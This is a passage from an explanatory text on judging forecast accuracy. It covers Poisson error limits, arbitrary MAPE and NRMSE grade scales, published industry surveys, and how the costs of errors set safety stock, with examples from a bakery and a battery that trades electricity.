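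Stefan de Kok, who runs a forecasting software company, makes a related objection in a commentary printed with Tichy's article. De Kok calls the approach a good correction but would rename the "perfect" curve "estimated best", because customers typically buy several units at a time. De Kok also finds the other grades arbitrary and would replace them with a range from the naive forecast to the estimated best. On that scale, the baker's method, with an MAE of 8 loaves, closes nearly all of the gap between the naive forecast's 10 and the Poisson limit of 7.97.

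De Kok adds that grouping by forecast can hide differences in difficulty. A product that sells 100 units on one unpredictable day a month can get a forecast of 100 for that day, which puts it in the same group as a product that sells 100 every day. The first product is much harder to forecast because the forecaster must also predict the day.

### When results look better than Poisson

A forecast can also score below the supposed minimum error, often because of stock-outs. Suppose the baker correctly forecasts average demand of 100 loaves, bakes exactly 100 and records only sales. On days when demand exceeds 100, the records show sales of 100 and therefore no forecast error. The MAE falls from 8 loaves to 4 and the WAPE to 4.2%, although the forecast is the same and some customers could not buy bread.

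Advance orders have a similar effect, but the improvement is real. The hospital's standing order raised the bakery's sales to 1,000 loaves, for which the Poisson limit is an MAE of 25 loaves. The baker's MAE was still 8, because 900 of those loaves were certain to sell. The Poisson limit applies only if the forecaster knows nothing about individual customers.

Tichy and colleagues list other causes of low error, including too few observations and testing a model on the data used to build it. In the extreme case, a "forecast" that copies the actual sales has a WAPE of zero. Bias can also make forecasts look good by putting them in the wrong group. If products that sell 10 a day get forecasts of 5, the forecaster judges their errors against the larger percentage errors allowed at 5. Tichy and colleagues therefore advise against trusting a good rating for noise unless the group's forecasts are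 also unbiased.

Even when a group of forecasts is unbiased, it can be hard to see that they missed a pattern. Tim Januschowski, who worked on forecasting at Amazon and used the method at the online fashion retailer Zalando, points out in another commentary on Tichy's article that slow sellers also sell more in the last quarter of the year, but the rise is hard to see in any one product. Suppose 1,000 products each sell 0.10 a day and the rate rises to 0.12 before Christmas. The best forecast under MAE is zero for every product before and after the change, with a WAPE of 100%. Total sales rise from 100 to 120 a day. That increase is twice the Poisson standard deviation of 10, so a week of totals would make the missed rise clear. Januschowski plots total demand against the total forecast for this reason.

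## Thresholds, industry surveys and the cost of errors

Managers usually judge a percentage error by a table of grades or an industry average, and few compare it with a Poisson limit or a naive forecast. Grades and averages don't show how hard a manager's own data are to forecast, so it is safer to work out what the errors cost.

### Lewis's scale

The best-known grades for MAPE go back to Lewis's *Industrial and business forecasting methods* (1982), a practical guide to exponential smoothing and curve fitting. Montaño Moreno, Palmer Pol and colleagues (2013), in *Using the R-MAPE index as a resistant measure of forecast accuracy*, reprint the scale:

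| MAPE | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | Highly accurate |
| 10% to 20% | Good |
| 20% to 50% | Reasonable |
| Over 50% | Inaccurate |

They describe these as typical values for industrial and business data but give no evidence for the cut-offs. The word "typical" suggests that the values summarize the accuracy business forecasters usually achieved, not how accurate a forecast could be. The scale also does not account for the horizon, the length of the period or the number of items sold.

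The bakery's four holdout days show how little a good grade can mean. The table grades the baker's method and three forecasts that need no skill, first for the original sales and then with the hospital's standing order of 900 loaves a day:

| Forecast | MAPE | Grade | MAPE with standing order | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's method | 8.5% | Highly accurate | 0.8% | Highly accurate |
| Training average every day | 10.4% | Good | 1.0% | Highly accurate |
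| Last training day's sales every day | 14.6% | Good | 1.4% | Highly accurate |
| Naive, updated daily | 21.8% | Reasonable | 2.2% | Highly accurate |

The Tehran stock-market model, which did slightly worse than repeating the previous day's value, also earns the top grade.

Researchers now apply Lewis's scale well outside business data. *Multi-scale Invariant Fields* (2017) calls a MAPE of 10.5% for rainfall in a few rectangular areas a "verified certificate" of high accuracy, although Lewis grades 10.5% as only "good". The printed formula adds up the errors of nine areas and divides by eight. If all nine belong in the average, the MAPE is 9.3% and the forecast moves up a grade.

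*Predicting the frequency of positive laboratory submissions*, a 2025 paper on a pig disease in Ontario, uses the same four grades but acknowledges that no universal standard exists. Another 2025 paper, *Comparative effectiveness analysis of univariate time-series forecasting models for disease mortality rates*, sets the pass mark for forecasts of deaths from hypertensive heart disease at a MAPE below 20%. This can be very easy to achieve when a rate changes slowly. If a death rate falls by 2% a year, repeating the last known value for the next ten years gives a MAPE of about 12%, which is graded "good".

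A forecast's grade can also depend on the size of the counts being forecast. Chen, Hsieh and Chu (2025), in *Structural time series modelling for weekly forecasting of enterovirus*, forecast cases in Taiwan one week ahead. Their best model had a MAPE of 6.5% for ordinary visits to doctors and hospitals and 12.6% for visits to emergency departments. On Lewis's scale, the first is highly accurate and the second is good. But ordinary visits ranged from 250 to 26,170 a week and emergency visits from 10 to 1,583. Even if cases varied no more than Poisson counts, the smallest possible WAPE would be about 5% in a week with 250 expected visits and 25% in a week with 10. The smaller number of emergency visits may therefore explain part of the gap between the two grades.

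Cut-offs also differ between fields. *Machine Learning-Assisted Optimisation of the Laser Beam Powder Bed Fusion*, a 2026 paper on 3D-printed tool steel, requires a MAPE under 5% for a prediction to be acceptably accurate. A MAPE of 7% would miss that cut-off but still earn Lewis's top grade.

### Bands for the normalised RMSE

Solar forecasters have a similar scale for the NRMSE, which is the RMSE divided by the average. Urhuerhi and colleagues rate an NRMSE below 0.10 as excellent, 0.10 to 0.20 as good, 0.20 to 0.30 as fair and anything higher as poor. They take these bands from a 2015 paper by Mohammadi and colleagues on predicting solar radiation, and also give no evidence for the cut-offs.

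Over the whole year, the best Ibadan model had an NRMSE of 0.19 for total sunlight (rated good), 0.22 for the diffuse light scattered by the sky (fair) and 0.33 for direct sunlight (poor). Direct sunlight is harder to predict because a passing cloud can block it completely. In a French study cited by the Ibadan paper, Benali and colleagues compared three methods for forecasting sunlight one to six hours ahead, and the best had an NRMSE of 34% to 49% for direct sunlight. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the Ibadan models used recorded weather, including the type of cloud. Still, if even the best available method is always rated poor, the rating reflects the difficulty of predicting clouds more than the forecaster's skill.

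Conversely, a forecast without any skill can be rated "fair", as in another study they cite, where a naive forecast of hourly sunlight had an NRMSE of 26.2%.

The grade can even depend on whether the test includes nighttime hours. Urhuerhi and colleagues left out the hours from 7 p.m. to 6 a.m., when there is no sunlight to forecast. If they had kept those twelve hours and correctly forecast zero for each, the number of hours would have doubled while the total squared error stayed the same. The RMSE would have been divided by √2, but the average sunlight would have fallen by half. The NRMSE for total sunlight would therefore have risen from 0.19 to about 0.27, and the grade would have dropped from good to fair.

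### Grades for spare parts

*Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a forecasting system for a car maker that sells about 6,000 spare parts in more than 90 countries. Its scorecard shows planners the share of parts with a MAPE below 10%, from 10% to 20%, from 20% to 40%, and above 40%. Venkatachalam doesn't explain the choice of bands, which are close to Lewis's except that the third ends at 40%.

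Many of these parts sell only a handful of units a year. If monthly sales are Poisson, a planner who knows the exact sales rate of each part would still see them spread over the bands. The table uses the WAPE, because MAPE is undefined in a month without sales:

| Average monthly sales | Smallest WAPE | Scorecard band | Lewis's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | Above 40% | Inaccurate |
| 4 | 39% | 20% to 40% | Reasonable |
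| 16 | 19.8% | 10% to 20% | Good |
| 64 | 10.0% | Around 10% | Highly accurate or good |

For perfectly forecast parts, the bands would therefore show little except how many units the company sells.

The scorecard is more useful for comparisons within the company. Venkatachalam gives an invented example in which 28% of large items and 12% of small items have errors above 40%, and advises fixing the large ones first. If the large items also sell in larger numbers, they should be easier to forecast, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The scorecard also weights errors by revenue, since roughly 10% of the parts bring in 80% of it, and shows whether each country's errors are rising or falling from month to month.

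Fixed bands are defensible for this kind of sorting if the items in a group sell at similar rates and are forecast over the same horizon. They also make sense when the threshold comes from outside the forecast, for example when a supplier's contract includes a fine for deliveries more than 10% off the plan.

### What companies report

An industry average seems a better standard, because it at least comes from real forecasts. Kolassa (2008), in *Can We Obtain Valid Benchmarks from Published Surveys of Forecast Accuracy?*, collects the main published figures. Teresa McCarthy and colleagues compared surveys of forecasters from 1984, 1995 and 2006. The table gives the MAPEs for forecasts up to three months ahead, with the number of answers in brackets:

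| What the company forecast | 1984 | 1995 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 8% (61) | 10% (1) | 15% (1) |
| Whole company | 7% (81) | 28% (2) | 29% (5) |
| Product line | 11% (92) | 10% (4) | 12% (6) |
| Single product | 16% (96) | 18% (14) | 21% (5) |
| Single product at one location | no figure | 24% (17) | 34% (7) |
| Published weighted average | 15% | 16% | 24% |

Forecast accuracy seems to have worsened while computers and forecasting methods improved greatly. McCarthy and colleagues suggested that forecasters had become less familiar with complex methods, and that companies sold more products and had changed their error measures. Kolassa suspects that different companies answered the surveys each time.

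Another cause may be a change in the mix of forecasting tasks. The hardest task, forecasting a single product at one location, doesn't appear in 1984 but accounts for 17 of the 38 answers in 1995 and 7 of the 24 in 2006. The error for product lines hardly changed. The published averages are also hard to reconstruct, since weighting each figure by its number of answers gives about 11%, 20% and 24%.

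The Institute of Business Forecasting surveyed people at its conferences. In its 2006 results, the average MAPE one month ahead was 26% for single products, 18% for product categories and 13% for total sales. We would expect this order because errors partly cancel when products are combined. The small samples also produce stranger results. Consumer-goods companies reported an error of 15% for total sales one month ahead and only 8% a year ahead, but 21 companies gave the first figure and three the second. Companies that send people to forecasting conferences may also forecast better than others.

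The M2-competition avoided the problem of self-reported errors. Makridakis and colleagues gave forecasters 23 series from four companies and let them ask the companies for information. Kolassa reports the MAPEs one year ahead:

| Company's data | Average of 17 methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Residential construction | 19.3% | 13.5% |
| Cars | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Drugs | 28.1% | 23.0% |

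The "best" method is the one with the lowest average error over horizons of up to 15 months, so it could still do worse than the average at one year, as it did for cars. The best method's error was six times as large for drugs as for paper. Makridakis and colleagues attributed such gaps to differences in seasonality and noise, with drug sales fluctuating much more than paper sales. If a drug company took the paper company's 3.8% as its target, none of the 17 methods would come close to meeting it.

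### Why Kolassa rejects outside targets

Kolassa's main objection is that a benchmark requires comparable conditions, which the surveys don't provide. Canned soup and lawn mowers are both consumer products, but lawn-mower sales depend on the weather in early summer, while the soup manufacturer controls the timing of the promotions that drive its sales. Even for the same soup, demand is harder to forecast for one shop than for the national warehouse that supplies all the shops, and harder to forecast by day than by month.

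Companies also keep different records. A shop records only its sales, so if it runs out of strawberries it doesn't know how many more it could have sold. A manufacturer that supplies other companies usually knows what they ordered, even if it couldn't deliver. The surveys also don't distinguish between a company with a mature planning process and one with a part-time employee and a spreadsheet.

Readers also can't be sure that all companies calculated the same thing. Gilliland (2012), in *More on forecasting benchmarks*, made this complaint about a later online survey, which reported average errors of 39% for consumer packaged goods and 36% for chemicals but didn't make clear how it had computed them. The choice of formula can matter a great deal. In the example of the bakery's power cut, the same five days gave a MAPE of 987% and a WAPE of 32%.

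Better surveys probably wouldn't solve the problem. Even among grocers, a fairly uniform group, Kolassa had seen normal MAPEs from 20% to 60% for one-week-ahead forecasts of weekly sales, depending on the number of fast sellers, promotions, price changes, fresh produce and the quality of the data. Many retailers also keep their forecasting secret. Some threatened legal action if Kolassa's employer revealed even that the retailer was considering an automatic ordering system.

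An industry average also includes companies that forecast badly, so matching it may not be an achievement. In Morlidge's first two businesses, for instance, about a quarter of the products had forecasts worse than the naive one.

Kolassa concludes that companies should stop looking for outside targets and examine their own process instead. They should audit how they collect data and produce forecasts, choose measures that fit their business, and keep old forecasts as well as old sales. A company that overwrites last January's forecast with February's can't find out how accurate the January forecast was. If it keeps both forecasts and sales, it can check whether a new method or team reduced the error.

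This advice works better if a company also tracks the naive forecast's error, because the company's data can become easier or harder to forecast. Suppose its MAPE falls from 30% to 25% in a year, while the naive forecast's MAPE on the same products falls from 40% to 30%. The company would report an improvement, even though its error has risen from 75% to 83% of the naive forecast's. An audit can't replace measuring forecast errors, because a sound process can still produce inaccurate forecasts.

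Kolassa allows that published figures can serve as a very rough first approximation. A company can reasonably use them to look for gross faults. If its error is three times that of similar companies for the same kind of product, level, horizon and measure, it should check its data and methods. An error slightly above or below the average is no reason for alarm or satisfaction.

### How many extra loaves to bake

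Neither grades nor surveys tell the baker how many loaves to bake. For that, the error in loaves is the most useful figure. Suppose the baker wants to run out of bread on only one day in twenty. If the errors are normal and unbiased, the baker should bake

forecast + 1.645 × RMSE

because a normal variable exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. With an RMSE of 8.37 loaves, the extra amount, called the safety stock, is 13.8 loaves. Running out on one day in ten would take 10.7 extra loaves, and on one day in a hundred 19.5.

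The hospital's standing order leaves the errors in loaves unchanged, so the baker still needs 14 extra loaves. If the baker instead added 14% to every forecast, that would mean 14 extra loaves before the order and 140 after it.

The formula assumes the forecast has no bias. The baker's forecasts were 2 loaves too high on average, and the standard deviation of the errors is 8.12 once this bias is removed. If the bias is real, 11.4 extra loaves are enough. Four days of data are too few to tell whether it is, and they give only a rough estimate of the RMSE, with a standard error of about 35%, so the right safety stock could easily be 9 loaves or 19.

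To decide how much spare flour to keep, the baker needs the forecast error over the whole time until the next delivery. If deliveries take four days and the daily errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is √4 = 2 times the daily one, and the baker needs spare flour for 27.5 loaves. If a busy spell made every day's error the same, the standard deviation would be four times the daily one, and the baker would need spare flour for 55 loaves.

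Cutting the RMSE by one loaf saves the baker about 1.6 extra loaves a day. The baker can compare that saving with the cost of a more accurate method. For products that keep, the saving may be small. RELEX Solutions' *What is a good level of forecast accuracy?*, a page by a company that sells planning software, points out that a moderate increase in safety stock can be cheaper than having a planner spend time improving the forecast. Morlidge likewise separates the business impact of an error from its size, since a company may tolerate large errors that cost little.

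### When one kind of error costs more

One day in twenty is an arbitrary target. A baker who knows the cost of each kind of error can calculate a better one. Suppose a loaf costs €1 to make and sells for €4, and unsold loaves are worthless. Each leftover loaf then costs €1 and each missed sale €3. Baking one more loaf saves €3 if there is a customer for it and wastes €1 if there isn't. It pays as long as

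chance of selling it × 3 > chance of not selling it × 1

so the baker should stop when the chance of meeting all demand reaches 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. In general, this chance should be the cost of a missed sale divided by the sum of the two costs. For normal errors, a 75% chance means baking 0.674 standard deviations above the forecast, or 5.6 loaves.

Baking exactly the forecast would cost an average of €13.40 a day in leftovers and missed sales. Adding 5.6 loaves would lower that to €10.60. A new method would need a 20% lower RMSE to save as much without the extra loaves. On the four holdout days, baking 6 extra loaves saved more, cutting the total cost from €56 to €32, but that was luck, because both under-forecasts happened to be exactly 6 loaves.

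If the ingredients of a cake cost €3 and it sells for €4, the baker should instead make fewer cakes than the forecast, because an unsold cake loses €3 and a missed sale only €1. Kolassa notes that excess stock tends to cost more than lost sales for fresh produce and for electronics that soon become obsolete, while lost sales can cost more for canned goods and raw materials. The cost of an error also depends on the forecast horizon. A forecast that is too low for next week leaves a shelf empty for a few days, but one that is too low for next year may lead a retailer to drop a profitable product.

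MAE, MAPE and WAPE ignore the direction of an error, so they can be lower for the more expensive forecast. At the bread prices above, forecasts that are always 12 loaves too high cost €12 a day. The baker's method cost €14 a day, although its MAE is 8 loaves rather than 12.

Some forecasters therefore measure the cost directly. *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (2021), on electricity demand, reports the following percentage alongside MAPE:

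(cost when planning with the forecast − cost when planning with the actual value) / cost when planning with the actual value

If the bakery planned with the actual value, it would bake exactly what customers want, at €1 per loaf. Using the forecasts adds 15%, 15%, 8% and 18% to this cost on the four days, an average of 14%. If the bakery bakes 6 loaves more than forecast each day, the average falls to 9.1%. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the measure depends on both the forecast and the rule for using it. Like MAPE, it gives cheap and expensive days equal weight.

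### A battery that needed more than a better forecast

Someone who relies on a forecast can lose money even if its errors are well below those of a simple benchmark. Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, studied a battery that buys electricity in cheap hours and sells it in expensive ones. The owner must commit to a schedule a day ahead, before knowing the prices. The test used French prices on 939 days from January 2024 to July 2026 and a battery that can deliver 1 megawatt for two hours.

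The simple forecast, the average price for the same month and hour, had an RMSE of €39.2 per megawatt-hour. An owner who used only this forecast would earn €47,500 a year, 78% of the €61,100 possible with perfect knowledge. Better forecasts could therefore add at most €13,600 a year.

Le Roux-Tardif then created artificial forecasts by adding random noise to the true prices, and tried three rules for turning them into schedules. One took the forecast at face value, and the other two blended it with the average price, giving it less weight the noisier it was. The owner did better than with the average price alone only if the forecast's RMSE was below a threshold between 10 and 20 euros. That threshold was between a quarter and a half of the simple forecast's error, so a forecast with an RMSE 20% lower than the simple forecast's would still have reduced the owner's income.

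The explanation is that the battery's income depends mainly on which hours are cheapest and which are most expensive. Suppose the prices in four hours are 50, 60, 60 and 70 euros, and the owner buys one megawatt-hour in the hour with the lowest forecast and sells one in the hour with the highest:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | RMSE | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 | | |
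| Forecast A | 80 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 30 | +20 |
| Forecast B | 65 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 10.6 | −20 |

Forecast A is 30 euros too high in every hour but ranks the hours correctly by price. Forecast B has about a third of the RMSE, but an owner who follows it sells in the cheapest hour and buys in the most expensive. The average price by month and hour resembles forecast A, because it is often wrong about the price level but usually right about which hours are expensive. Random noise tends to scramble the order of the hours.

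Le Roux-Tardif tested this on the French data:

| What the owner knows | Income per year |
|---|---|
| All prices | €61,100 |
| Only the correct order of the hours | €59,700 |
| Only the average price by month and hour | €47,500 |
| Forecast with an RMSE of 40, blended with the average price | about €41,000 |
| Forecast with an RMSE of 40, taken at face value | about €31,000 |
| All prices, but with the cheapest and most expensive swapped | €28,600 |

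Knowing only the order of the prices was enough to earn 90% of the possible gain. Swapping two prices in an otherwise perfect forecast cut income by more than half.

Le Roux-Tardif proposes scoring each pair of hours +1 if the forecast puts their prices in the right order and −1 if it doesn't, then averaging these scores, weighted by the difference between the two actual prices. The average is 1 for forecast A and −1 for forecast B. Le Roux-Tardif presents it as a candidate to report beside the income, since nobody has yet tested it on real forecasts.

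The break-even point of 10 to 20 euros isn't a general rule either. The study covers one kind of battery trading in one market, and its noise had no bias, unlike many real forecast errors. When Le Roux-Tardif made the errors more realistic, by giving neighbouring hours similar errors and making some hours harder to forecast, the losses shrank and the break-even point rose from about 10 to 20 euros. A different trading rule would also change it. An owner who traded less when the order of the hours was uncertain would lose less, and one who made the best possible use of the forecast could never do worse on average than by ignoring it.

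Judging a forecast by what its errors cost is therefore most defensible when one person uses it for one decision and can say what each error costs. It doesn't work for a forecast with many users. A factory that needs the same French prices for its annual budget would lose little if the forecast put some hours in the wrong order, but forecast A, which is always 30 euros too high, would ruin its budget. Someone who sells forecasts to both the battery owner and the factory can report the error in euros and compare it with that of a simple forecast, but each buyer has to work out the cost themselves.
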